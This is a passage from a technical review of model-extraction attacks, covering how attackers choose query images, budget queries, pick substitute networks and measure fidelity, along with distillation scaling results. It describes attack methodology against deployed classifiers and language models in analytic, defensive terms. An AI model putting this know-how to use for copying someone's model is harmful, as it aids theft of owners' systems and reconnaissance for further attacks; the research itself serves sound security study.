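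Unrelated queries help less as the attacker gets more original data. With half of the original training set, they improved the copy by at most 1.4%. Whether the target returns probabilities or hard labels matters most when the attacker has few original examples. With 500 original examples plus noise, switching from probabilities to hard labels cut the copy's accuracy from 47.24% to 26.43%. With 5,000 plus noise, the switch changed accuracy by only 1.25 points.

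A difference in the number of queries may explain why some earlier results seemed to favour unrelated pictures. Correia-Silva and colleagues reached 94% accuracy with unrelated pictures and 90% with problem-domain pictures, but Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the first attack used about 3.4 million queries and the second 269,000.

### Harder pictures from the same pool

A fairer test of difficulty draws all the pictures from one collection and varies only how the attacker chooses them. Jindal and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 30,000 ImageNet photographs, using hard labels and ResNet-34 targets. The table gives the percentage agreement between copy and target. The last column is for a classifier of 200 bird species.

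| Choice of pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.88 | 42.78 | 61.17 | 36.90 |
| Those one network is least sure of | 75.26 | 40.80 | 56.28 | 32.05 |
| Those most unlike one another | 75.71 | 42.77 | 61.19 | 37.68 |
| Those five networks dispute most | 83.82 | 47.95 | 66.10 | 36.46 |

On all four tasks, choosing the pictures that were hardest for a single network gave a worse copy than choosing pictures at random. Jindal and colleagues suggest that a single network may select noisy pictures that harm its training. An ImageNet photograph can confuse a bird classifier because it shows a rare bird or because it shows an unrelated object, such as a teapot.

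Choosing pictures by how much five networks disagree about them gave scores 5 to 7 points higher than the earlier methods on three of the tasks. Those scores come from a majority vote of the five networks, while the earlier methods train only one. A vote usually beats a single network even when both learn from the same pictures, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from the choice of pictures. A better baseline would be a majority vote of five networks trained on randomly chosen pictures.

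Choosing more varied pictures helped on some of the harder tasks. When Jindal and colleagues added a step to do this in a related version of their method, agreement rose from 64.92% to 69.65% on Caltech-256 and from 41.68% to 50.17% on the bird species, but hardly changed on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

Oliynyk and colleagues tested active learning, in which an early version of the copy helps to choose the next pictures. Their method finds pictures near the boundaries between classes, then chooses a spread of them. They used generated pictures and a ResNet-18 copy to attack three targets. Active learning raised fidelity by an average of 0.4 points at 1,000 queries and 0.3 points at 5,000, but lowered it in three of those six attacks. At 10,000 queries it raised fidelity against all three targets, by an average of 4.5 points, and at 20,000 the average gain was 2.8 points. They suggest that with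 few queries the early copy has learned too little to identify useful pictures.

Selecting which pictures to query can sometimes greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, 10,000 selected pictures gave 78.55% fidelity, more than the full set of 45,000. The same was true for the pretrained target but not for SimpleNet. Selection helped less when the pictures were real photographs. The optimised attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 beat random choice by only 0.5 to 1.7 points at budgets of up to 20,000 queries.

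They also tried making pictures harder by altering them slightly so that they lay close to a decision boundary of the current copy. This lowered fidelity in 9 of the 15 attacks that used generated data. Each altered picture used a query that could have labelled a new picture, so the harder data was also less varied.

Shafran and colleagues note that general research on active learning reports only modest gains on CIFAR-10, up to 7% when 5% of the dataset is labeled and up to 5% when 10% is labeled. They therefore suspect that the much larger gains in some extraction papers come mainly from good access to original data.

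### Harder tasks

The difficulty of the target's task affects every attacker, whichever pictures they send. In Raj and Varma's experiments, a ViT-L/16 copy of a ViT-L/16 target did far better on CIFAR-10 than on the other two tasks, but the tasks differ in several ways at once.

| | CIFAR-10 | Indoor-67 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (%) | 94.28 | 60.52 | 62.94 |
| Target's accuracy (%) | 97.61 | 87.39 | 94.13 |
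| Classes | 10 | 67 | 256 |
| Attacker's training pictures per class, on average | 450 | 67 | 18 |
| Target's training images | 50,000 | 14,280 | 23,380 |
| Size of the original images | 32 × 32 pixels | at least 200 pixels on the shorter side | varies |

With the same 5,000 queries, the attacker had 25 times as many pictures per class for CIFAR-10 as for Caltech-256. More queries for the tasks with more classes might close part of the gap, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from difficulty.

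The number of classes does not fully explain how often a copy agrees with its target. Caltech-256 has almost four times as many classes as Indoor-67, yet the ViT-L/16 copy agreed with its target more often on Caltech-256 for all 13 targets that Raj and Varma tested on both tasks. The attacker's pictures came from ImageNet, which mostly shows single objects, so they resemble Caltech-256 far more than Indoor-67's photographs of rooms.

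The random-choice results of Jindal and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their Caltech-256 and bird-species targets had similar accuracy (78.43% and 77.11%) and similar numbers of classes (256 and 200), but agreement was 61.17% for Caltech-256 and 36.90% for bird species. Telling bird species apart depends on small details, and few ImageNet photographs show them. A task can thus be hard to copy because the attacker's images rarely show the differences between its classes.

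Shafran and colleagues come closer to isolating difficulty by holding the number of classes and the kind of data constant. They copied classifiers for house-number digits and CIFAR-10, both of which have ten classes, using original images in each case. Five percent of the training data was enough to copy the digit classifier successfully, but on CIFAR-10 even 10% left the copy 16 points less accurate than the target. They suspect that simple boundaries nearly separate the digits. They also found that replacing a ResNet-34 target for CIFAR-10 with a smaller ResNet-18 or a larger ResNet-50 made hardly any difference to the attack. This supports Oliynyk and colleagues' proposal to judge exposure by the target's task rather than its size.

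### What more queries cost

An attacker who cannot get better images can send more queries, but with original images the gains shrink quickly. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 queries added 8.5 points of fidelity against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and going from 10,000 to 45,000 added 2.4.

Shafran and colleagues set out when copying saves money. Let n be the number of pictures the owner needs, p the price of a label and c the cost of obtaining a picture, and let n′, p′ and c′ be the same quantities for the attacker. Copying is cheaper when

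n′(p′ + c′) < n(p + c)

They estimate that having people label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon at 2024 prices, assuming the images themselves are free. An attack with 20 million generated queries is cheaper than Amazon's labeling only if each answer costs less than $0.00012. With 3,000 original images, the break-even price is $0.80 per answer. They conclude that the practical threat from copying is often exaggerated, because the attacker's costs are comparable to the owner's.

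That conclusion is convincing for attacks with millions of queries, but less so for smaller ones. Oliynyk and colleagues give a 2023 Amazon price of about $0.001 per query for the first million. At that price, 45,000 queries cost $45, and having the target label all of CIFAR-10 would cost $60, a small fraction of what human labelling costs. Two earlier attacks with generated data used eight million queries, which would cost up to $8,000. They reached 84.51% and 87.93% accuracy from hard labels, while Oliynyk and colleagues reached 78.52% with 45,000 queries. The targets and methods also differed, so the extra queries account for only part of the gap.

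When the attacker knows what a generated picture should show, the target's answer may add little. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, trained a substitute on generated pictures, using the class named in each prompt as the label. The substitute was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before any queries to the target, and 200,000 queries raised that to 87.86%, compared with about 93% for the target. Queries helped more on CIFAR-100, where 150,000 of them raised accuracy from 45.5% to 60.5%.

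More queries can also fail to help. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) copied a 70-billion-parameter language model into an 8-billion-parameter one, using 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. As the budget grew, accuracy on test tasks rose slightly for one of the four attacks, stayed level for another and fell for the other two. For the two attacks that did not lose accuracy, the copy's answers became much less similar to the target's at 10,000 queries. Copying written answers differs in many ways from copying image labels, so this is only a reason not to assume that a larger budget is always better.

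For image classifiers, suitable pictures are likely to be scarcer than money for queries. Limiting the number of queries per customer gives an owner less protection against attackers who already have such pictures. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a limit of 5,000 queries would have held the copy made from generated pictures to about 70% fidelity, but an attacker with original images would still have reached 89%. Where pictures are hard to obtain and need expert labels, as with medical scans, the people best placed to copy a classifier are those who already hold similar pictures. They also save the most on expert labelling by using the target classifier's labels.

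## Whether the copy should share the target's mistakes

Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 original images and a pretrained ResNet-34 to copy a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. The copy classified 96.67% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.61% for the target. The higher accuracy benefits a thief who wants a free classifier, but the copy is a failure for an attacker on reconnaissance because it lacks most of the faults the attacker wanted to study.

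### Right answers copied and mistakes copied

Let A be the target's accuracy. Let c be the share of the target's correct answers that the copy repeats, and w the share of its errors that the copy repeats by giving the same wrong label. The target is right on a fraction A of the test images and wrong on the remaining 1 − A, so

Fidelity = A·c + (1 − A)·w

For this copy, Oliynyk and colleagues report c = 98.44% and w = 21.13%, which gives

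0.9361 × 0.9844 + 0.0639 × 0.2113 ≈ 0.9215 + 0.0135 = 0.935

The test set has 10,000 images, so the percentages convert directly into counts.

| | Copy is right | Copy repeats the target's wrong label | Copy gives a different wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target is right | 9,215 | – | 146 | 9,361 |
| Target is wrong | 452 | 135 | 52 | 639 |

The copy corrected 71% of the target's errors. Each correction raises the copy's accuracy but lowers its fidelity to the target. Because this copy was 3.06 percentage points more accurate than its target, its fidelity cannot be above 96.94%.

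The copy probably repeated so few errors because the attacker used the target's own training images. The target's labels for those images should be nearly perfect, so the copy in effect learned CIFAR-10 from the true labels. The pretrained ResNet-34 target, which did learn from the true labels, reached 97.14%, only half a point more than the copy.

### Why better targets give higher fidelity

Oliynyk and colleagues found that a strong attacker's copies have higher fidelity when the target is more accurate. With 45,000 original images, pretrained ResNet-34 copies reached 91.95% fidelity to SimpleNet (91.76% accurate), 93.50% to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch (93.61% accurate) and 96.84% to the pretrained ResNet-34 (97.14% accurate). They attribute this to copies learning a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes.

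Most of this effect follows arithmetically from the target's higher accuracy. If c and w stay fixed, each extra point of target accuracy adds c − w points of fidelity, or about 0.77 points with the values above. Raising A from 93.61% to 97.14% would therefore add 2.7 points, and the actual gain was 3.3. The share of correct answers copied (c) fell slightly, to 98.18%, so the rest of the gain came from the share of mistakes copied (w), which rose to 51.40%.

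Oliynyk and colleagues speculate that w rose because the target and the copy were both pretrained. It may also have risen because the better target made only 286 errors, probably on images that are hard or ambiguous for any network. A SimpleNet copy, which had no pretraining, also repeated 44% of those errors.

The pattern reverses when the attacker has poor data. With 45,000 generated pictures, ResNet-18 copies repeated 82.5% of the correct answers from SimpleNet, 80.1% from the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and 75.1% from the pretrained ResNet-34, which was the most accurate target.

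*MER-Inspector* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between accuracy and fidelity on 16 architectures and five datasets. The attacker had the target's architecture, training images and probabilities. Across these attacks, target accuracy and fidelity had a correlation of 0.94.

They also looked for a theoretical measure of risk, using the neural tangent kernel. This theory approximates a very wide network by a linear function of the changes that training makes to its parameters:

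f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + Δθ · ∇f₀(x)

Here f₀ is the network before training, Δθ is the change in its parameters, and ∇f₀(x) measures how strongly each parameter affects the output for x. In this approximation, copying a target means recovering Δθ from its answers. Zhang and colleagues derived an upper bound on the disagreement between copy and target, which grows with a quantity they call model recovery complexity:

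r = Δfᵀ Θ⁻¹ Δf

The vector Δf lists how much training changed the target's outputs on its training images, and the matrix Θ records how similarly the network responds to each pair of images. A target with a higher r should be harder to copy. The theory supports r, but Zhang and colleagues describe accuracy as an empirical measure without a robust theoretical foundation.

Accuracy and recovery complexity were each used to predict which of two targets, trained on the same dataset, an attacker would copy more faithfully. Accuracy picked correctly in 89.78% of pairs from different architecture families but in only 53.70% of pairs from the same family. Recovery complexity picked correctly in 55.38% of pairs across families and 88.89% within them, though the within-family test had only 54 pairs. A predictor that used both measures was right for 89.58% of all pairs, compared with 85.00% for accuracy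 alone.

Much of the high correlation between target accuracy and copy fidelity comes from differences between model families. On CIFAR-10, the four transformer targets were 81% to 84% accurate and their copies reached 72% to 73% fidelity, while the other targets were 91% to 95% accurate and their copies reached 80% to 90%. Zhang and colleagues trained the transformer targets for 400 passes through the data, because they learn slowly, but trained the copies for only 100, so some of the transformers' copies may have needed more training. Among the three ResNets, accuracy rose with depth from 90.94% to 92.41%, while fidelity fell from 81.35% to 80.31%.

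The target's parameter count had no clear relationship with fidelity (the correlation was −0.28 on CIFAR-10), which is further evidence that a classifier's size is a poor guide to how easily it can be copied.

An owner has little to gain from making the target less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 to resist adversarial examples, its accuracy fell by 13.4 points, but the copy's fidelity fell by only 4.0.

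### Why target accuracy is not a ceiling

Oliynyk and colleagues write that fidelity does not exceed the target's accuracy, which they call a limiting factor. This is true of all 15 of their attacks with original data in which target and copy have the same architecture. But the formula sets no such limit. Fidelity is higher than A whenever

(1 − A)·w > A·(1 − c)

A copy's fidelity exceeds the target's accuracy only if the copy repeats more of the target's mistakes than it loses of the target's correct answers. The copy in the table above repeated 135 mistakes and lost 146 correct answers, so it fell short by 11 images. When the same kind of network copied SimpleNet, it repeated 160 mistakes and lost 141 correct answers, so its fidelity (91.95%) was higher than SimpleNet's accuracy (91.76%).

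A margin of 19 images in 10,000 could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about √(160 + 141) ≈ 17 images. Other experiments give clearer cases. Jagielski and colleagues copied a house-number digit classifier that was 97.36% accurate. With 4,000 queries and a method that also learns from images the target has not labelled, their copy reached 97.61% fidelity. The graph network discussed earlier was right about 62% of the time, and its copies agreed with it 80% to 86% of the time.

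The largest set of exceptions comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. All 16 copies agreed with their targets more often than the targets were right. One target had 74.67% accuracy and its copy had 83.24% fidelity, so the copy must have repeated at least a third of the target's mistakes. (The reported fidelity is the highest reached on the test images during training, so it somewhat overstates how good the copies were.) On CIFAR-10, none of the 16 copies had fidelity above its target's accuracy. The CelebA classes combine whether a face has heavy make-up, a slightly open mouth and a smile. These are often matters of degree, so the targets may have consistently drawn the line in different places from the official labels, and a copy can learn consistent mistakes much more easily than accidental ones.

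The target's accuracy, A, makes more sense as a reference point. A perfect classifier has c = 1 and w = 0, so its fidelity is A even if its maker never queried the target. A copy with fidelity above A must share some of the target's mistakes.

Sharing mistakes doesn't prove that the copy learned them from the target, because separately trained networks also make some of the same errors. Jagielski and colleagues copied a target trained on a billion Instagram images and compared the copies with networks trained on ImageNet's own labels. A 200-layer ResNet trained on those labels, without any queries to the target, reached 95.11% on a looser version of fidelity based on the five most likely classes. Training on the target's answers for about 1.3 million images raised this to 96.24%. An owner who runs a trial attack should also train a network without queries as a control, since otherwise high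 fidelity may mostly reflect that both networks are good at the task.

### Choosing a copy for its mistakes

The choice of substitute affects which part of the target's behaviour the attacker copies. The table shows three copies of the SimpleNet target, each made with 45,000 original images. The counts follow from the accuracies and fidelities that Oliynyk and colleagues report.

| Copy | Correct answers repeated (of 9,176) | Mistakes repeated (of 824) | Mistakes corrected | Fidelity | Accuracy |
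|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 8,702 (94.8%) | 359 (43.6%) | 325 | 90.61% | 90.27% |
| ResNet-18 | 8,984 (97.9%) | 187 (22.7%) | 544 | 91.71% | 95.28% |
| ResNet-34 | 9,035 (98.5%) | 160 (19.4%) | 594 | 91.95% | 96.29% |

The ResNet-34 copy has the highest fidelity but repeats fewer than half as many of the target's mistakes as the SimpleNet copy. Fidelity counts every image equally, and the target's correct answers outnumber its mistakes eleven to one. The ResNet-34 copy matches 333 more of the target's correct answers than the SimpleNet copy does and 199 fewer of its mistakes, so its fidelity is higher overall.

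This doesn't make SimpleNet the obvious choice for reconnaissance. The SimpleNet copy was wrong on 973 images, and on 37% of them it gave the target's wrong label. The ResNet-34 copy was wrong on only 371, and 43% of those errors matched the target's. SimpleNet repeated more of the target's mistakes largely because it made more mistakes of every kind. An attacker who can check each suspected weakness with another query might prefer its longer list, while one who cannot would do better with the ResNet-34. (For adversarial examples, the evidence from *PRADA* favoured a copy that resembles the target.)

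The attacker's data also affect which mistakes the copy learns. The next table gives the percentage of the target's errors that ResNet-18 copies repeated when the target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch.

| Attacker's data | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (original) | 40.8 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 29.9 |
| CINIC-10 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 41.9 | 43.2 |

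More original images made the copy repeat fewer of the target's mistakes, while more CINIC-10 images made it repeat more. The same happened with the SimpleNet target, where the share of repeated mistakes fell from 33.6% to 22.7% with original images and rose from 37.7% to 43.1% with CINIC-10. The pretrained target made too few mistakes to show a clear trend.

The copy made with 5,000 original images and the one made with 45,000 CINIC-10 images were almost equally accurate, at 89.11% and 89.43%, but the first repeated 35.8% of the target's mistakes and the second repeated 43.2%. The second copy probably repeated more because it learned from the wrong labels the target gave to unfamiliar CINIC-10 pictures. A weak copy will match some of the target's errors just by making many of its own, but these two copies were too close in accuracy for that to explain the difference.

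Original images still gave the higher fidelity, because the copy learned many more of the correct answers from them. But the case for using them is weaker if the attacker wants the copy to share the target's mistakes. The copy might learn both the correct answers and the mistakes from images that come from the original distribution but that the target did not see in training. Oliynyk and colleagues' experiment did not include any such images.

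### What randomness puts out of reach

Some of a target's answers depend on chance, because training starts from random parameters and presents the images in a random order, and the hardware can add small variations between otherwise identical runs. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect of this randomness on Fashion-MNIST. They gave the attacker the exact training setup and repeated each attack ten times. The table shows agreement in percent.

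| Inputs | Same starting parameters and image order | Both different |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6 | 67.1 |
| Random noise | 65.7 | 60.2 |

Knowing the target's random choices barely helped the attacker on ordinary images. It helped more on adversarial examples, but a quarter of the answers still differed. Jagielski and colleagues also found that copies agreed most easily on typical members of a class, so disagreements were concentrated on unusual images. Oliynyk and colleagues add that randomness mainly affects how a copy learns the target's mistakes, which fits the low values of w in their experiments.

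Jagielski and colleagues conclude that even an attacker with the exact training set cannot exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%. That limit applies only to their network and dataset. Zhang and colleagues reached 94.8% against one Fashion-MNIST target, and Oliynyk and colleagues reached 96.84% on CIFAR-10. Still, the Jagielski experiment shows why neither a larger substitute nor better data can be expected to reproduce every mistake the target makes. An attacker who calculates the target's parameters directly could avoid this limit, but those methods have worked only on small networks.

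### Equal scores, different answers

Because of randomness, an attacker could also end up with any of many copies that score about equally well. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, from June 2026, examines how much such copies differ. For each dataset, the researchers made a copy and produced thousands of variants by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. They measured "ambiguity", the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees with the original copy, and "discrepancy", the share on which the most divergent variant disagrees with it.

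On chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia, the variants kept a fidelity of about 96%. Ambiguity ranged from 30% to 74%, depending on the attack and on how many units were switched off, while discrepancy stayed below 4.4%. When the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, discrepancy was 8% to 10% even with few units switched off. These variants also differed in how they treated Black and white people, for example in how often they predicted a high income for each group.

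An X-ray counts as ambiguous if just one of the 5,000 variants at a given setting changes its label, so the ambiguity figures are less alarming than they sound. An attacker uses one copy, which makes discrepancy the more relevant measure. Two copies that each agree with the target on 96% of inputs can disagree with each other on at most 8%. That could still matter a great deal if the disagreements fall on cases where the attacker, or a patient, depends on the answer.

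The researchers made the variants by altering one copy rather than training new ones, and they used one target per dataset, with a substitute of the same architecture. They expect different architectures to produce more variation. Besides fidelity, they recommend measuring how much near-equivalent copies vary and, where relevant, how those copies treat different groups.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

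In their 2025 review of attack papers, Oliynyk and colleagues advise comparing two attacks only if the attackers have the same knowledge and the tests use the same images. They sort attacks by four kinds of data, three kinds of output, and whether the target and substitute share an architecture, which makes 24 combinations. No combination appears in more than 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter appear in none. They also ask researchers to report accuracy, fidelity, transferability and the number of queries together.

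Even this grouping is too coarse for questions about the substitute. It leaves out pretraining because many papers do not report it. Yet pretraining changed a copy's accuracy by 58 points in one experiment described earlier.

Comparing fidelity scores directly across studies can mislead, as two results on CIFAR-10 show. Zhang and colleagues attacked a WideResNet with 93.63% accuracy and reached 83.65% fidelity. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked a ResNet-34 with 93.61% accuracy and reached 93.50% fidelity. Both attackers had the original training images and used a substitute model with the target's architecture. Zhang's attacker saw the target's output probabilities, which should have helped, but scored about ten points lower. Pretraining is one likely reason for the gap, but the networks and training settings also differed.

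Comparing fidelity scores can mislead even within one paper if the targets differ in accuracy. The pretrained ResNet-34 copies of two targets, SimpleNet and a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, repeated almost the same share of their targets' correct answers (98.46% and 98.44%) and similar shares of their mistakes (19.4% and 21.1%). Their fidelities still differed by 1.55 points, almost entirely because one target was more accurate. Readers could see this if papers reported c and w alongside fidelity.

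*SoK*, the 2026 review of attacks that use explanations, similarly warns that its table of extraction results is "not a single leaderboard". To measure what an explanation adds, it recommends running the same attack with and without the explanation, keeping everything else fixed. The same rule applies when testing the effect of a substitute's size or an attacker's data. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, found that some reported improvements in calculating a target's parameters came from unfair comparisons, including between models of different sizes or trained with different random choices. A fair test of a larger substitute would give both networks the same pretraining, the same labelled images and equally careful tuning, and repeat each attack several times.

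## What distillation research says about student size and data

Extraction papers rarely include enough controlled runs to isolate the effect of a substitute's size, but some papers on knowledge distillation do. Researchers who distil a model also have to choose between using a larger student and training on more of the teacher's answers.

### The distillation loss

A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. In distillation, both networks first divide their logits by a number τ, the temperature. If z_a is the logit for class a, the probability of that class is

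exp(z_a/τ) / Σ_b exp(z_b/τ)

At a temperature of τ = 1, logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 95%, 5% and under 1%. At τ = 4, they give about 57%, 27% and 16%. A higher temperature therefore gives the unlikely classes more weight in training.

Let t_a be the teacher's probability for class a and s_a the student's. The distillation loss for one input is

L = −τ² Σ_a t_a log s_a

The factor τ² keeps the training signal from shrinking as the temperature rises. With a fixed teacher, lowering this loss also lowers the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ t_a log(t_a/s_a), which is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities are identical.

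When the teacher returns only a hard label, one t_a is 1 and the others are 0. At τ = 1, the formula then becomes the extraction loss given earlier. Many distillation recipes add a second term for the true labels, but the two main studies below mostly leave it out, as an attacker without true labels would have to.

### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens (words or parts of words). In some runs they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and data. In others they kept the student fixed and varied the teacher. They then fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs:

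L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| L_S | the student's loss on real text it has not seen (lower is better) | – |
| L_T | the teacher's loss on such text | – |
| L̃_S | the loss the same student would reach if trained on the same amount of text without a teacher | – |
| N_S | the student's parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary | – |
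| D_S | the number of tokens in the student's distillation data | – |
| A, α | how the student's size affects its ability to mimic the teacher | 2,243 and 0.321 |
| B, β | how the amount of data affects it | 24,181 and 0.637 |
| γ | the exponent on size and data together | 0.764 |
| c₀ | how the student's shortfall changes with the teacher's loss when the teacher is strong | 2.549 |
| c₁ | how much steeper that change becomes when the teacher is weak | 522.6 |
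| d₁ | the ratio of L_T to L̃_S at which one regime gives way to the other | 1.315 |
| f₁ | how gradual the switch is | 0.090 |

The loss without a teacher follows a simpler formula, which they fitted to separate runs:

L̃_S = 1.220 + (3,355/N_S^0.408 + 18,186/D_S^0.431)^0.452

Suppose the teacher has a loss of 2.20, which this second formula gives for a model with about 2.4 billion parameters trained on 48 billion tokens. The student has 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and would reach a loss of 2.37 without a teacher. In the distillation law, the three factors that follow L_T are 0.134, 0.387 and 2.257. Adding their product, 0.117, to L_T gives the distilled student a loss of about 2.32. The table shows the effect of giving the student four times the parameters, four times the data, or both.

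| Student | Parameters | Tokens | Loss without a teacher | Loss with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.32 |
| Larger | 4 billion | 20 billion | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| More data | 1 billion | 80 billion | 2.25 | 2.26 |
| Both | 4 billion | 80 billion | 2.11 | 2.21 |

More parameters lower the distilled student's loss by 0.08, and more data lowers it by 0.06. The law's typical error is about 1%, or 0.02, so these figures don't show that either is better. The small advantage for parameters comes from the last bracket of the law, where the size term is 2.90 and the data term is only 0.007. Extra data helps almost entirely by lowering L̃_S, while extra parameters help through both L̃_S and the bracket.

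In the last row, the teacher has become the limit, and a student with 4 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens would do better without it. Busbridge and colleagues found more generally that ordinary training matches or beats distillation given enough data or computing power. For a thief, a target is therefore worth copying only while suitable labelled data are scarce.

The formula always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, because every factor in its second term is positive. But in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, students larger than their teachers sometimes reached a lower loss. The formula is therefore least reliable when the student is more capable than its teacher, and an attacker is free to choose such a student.

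### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Improving the teacher usually improves the student up to a point, beyond which the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Under the fitted law, a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.45 with a teacher whose loss is 2.2, and 2.47 with a better teacher whose loss is 2.0. That difference is no larger than the law's error, but the same pattern appears in the measured runs.

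Busbridge and colleagues argue that the capacity gap is a gap in learning capacity, not just size. Learning capacity covers both the functions a network can express and how well training can find them. Their main evidence is that the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly were equally useful if their losses were equal. In a separate experiment with small networks, they gave the teacher more training data without changing the difference in size between teacher and student. The student again got worse after a certain point.

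They also prove that a gap can arise in a simple mathematical model, where each network is a weighted sum of basic functions with a limit on its total weight. Suppose the correct answer gives four functions a weight of 4 each. The root-sum-of-squares of the teacher's weights can be at most 5, and the student can use only the first function.

- A teacher that knows only the first function gives it the correct weight of 4, and the student copies that.
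- A teacher that knows all four has to spread its limited weight, so each function gets 2.5. This teacher is closer to the correct answer overall, but the student copies 2.5 and ends up further from it.

The better teacher puts part of its weight on functions the student can't learn. Real networks have no such explicit limit, so the example shows one way a gap can arise but doesn't prove that language models work this way.

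Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, also conclude from the scaling law that the capacity gap depends on the student's training budget as well as its parameter count. Someone distilling a model can respond to the gap by picking a weaker teacher, but an attacker cannot change the target and can only strengthen the student. The capacity gap therefore gives some support to the old advice about a minimum size, as long as "size" means ability to learn.

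### Why better image classifiers are still easier to copy

In every case in the scaling study, students' KL divergence from their teachers grew as the teachers improved. Extraction experiments on image classifiers mostly found the opposite, with copies agreeing more often with more accurate targets.

The two kinds of experiment use different measures, which could explain the conflict. Suppose a weak teacher gives two possible next words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the student matches them exactly. A better teacher gives 90% and 10%, and the student gives 70% and 30%. The student picks the teacher's top word both times, so agreement stays at 100%, but the divergence rises from 0 to 0.12.

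Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) report both measures in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, so we can use their experiment to test this explanation. Their teachers were ensembles, groups of networks whose probabilities they averaged, and each student was a single network of the same design. The two tasks were classifying ImageNet images and sorting IMDB film reviews into positive and negative.

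| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8 | 85.5 | 0.217 |
| | 3 | 76.4 | 87.8 | 0.157 |
| | 5 | 76.7 | 88.4 | 0.142 |
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4 | 86.5 | 0.124 |
| | 3 | 81.8 | 89.8 | 0.064 |
| | 5 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 0.052 |

Better teachers were easier to copy by both measures, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. The difference between pictures and text can't be either, because the same pattern holds for the film reviews. But an ensemble is an unusual kind of better teacher. Averaging smooths out the quirks of individual networks, which probably makes the answers easier to learn. A single, more capable teacher might behave differently.

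The nature of the task is a more likely explanation. A photograph usually has one correct label, and a better target and a competent copy both tend to give it. A sentence can continue in many ways, and the language models in the scaling study spread their probability over about 32,000 tokens. A better teacher more closely matches the real frequencies of these continuations, which a small student can't reproduce. Busbridge and colleagues found that their students had the most trouble where the teacher was most confident, presumably because the teacher had learned something the student had not.

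A student's ability relative to its teacher probably matters too. Many students in the scaling study were far weaker than their teachers, while copies of image classifiers are often about as capable as the target. When image copies were trained on poorer data, such as generated pictures, the pattern sometimes reversed. A capacity gap may therefore exist for image classifiers too, but not show up when the attacker has a strong substitute and good data.

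### Students that could match their teachers but did not

In 2021, Stanton and colleagues mainly asked whether students reproduce their teachers. Researchers had often assumed that they do, because distillation made small networks more accurate. To rule out a lack of capacity as the cause of any mismatch, Stanton's team gave many students the same architecture as the teacher.

Distillation produced a close copy on an easy task. The teacher was a small digit classifier trained on 200 images, and a student with the same architecture agreed with it on over 99% of test images. Reaching that level took the 60,000 MNIST digits and up to about 700,000 other handwritten characters. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on less than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 generated pictures added to the original training set.

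Those extra pictures raised agreement on test images, because more of the teacher's answers narrowed down which function the student should learn. But they lowered agreement on the training images to 95%, because the student had a harder set of answers to fit. The contrast was starker with heavy alterations to the images, such as rotations and colour changes. One combination cut training agreement to 60% for a student copying a single network. With a five-network teacher, the same combination still gave better test agreement than some milder alterations.

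To find out why training fell short, Stanton and colleagues used a smaller network, ResNet-20. The student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000. Perfect agreement was possible, since the student could have matched the teacher's parameters exactly. Training reached nearly 100% agreement when the student started from a mixture of 37.5% teacher parameters and 62.5% random ones, but not when 25% or less came from the teacher.

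An attacker can't start from the target's finished parameters. Starting from the same public pretrained network as the target might give a similar advantage, because fine-tuning may not move the target far from that network's parameters. This is a guess, and in Stanton and colleagues' test, starting the student from the teacher's random initial parameters didn't improve agreement (77.1% against 77.2%).

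These results suggest that a larger student helps little once it is about as capable as the teacher. Doubling the student's depth raised agreement by 2 to 3 points at most, and going from 56 to 110 layers improved accuracy but not agreement. Adding data raised agreement more reliably, but an attacker may also need to train longer or tune more carefully to benefit from it.

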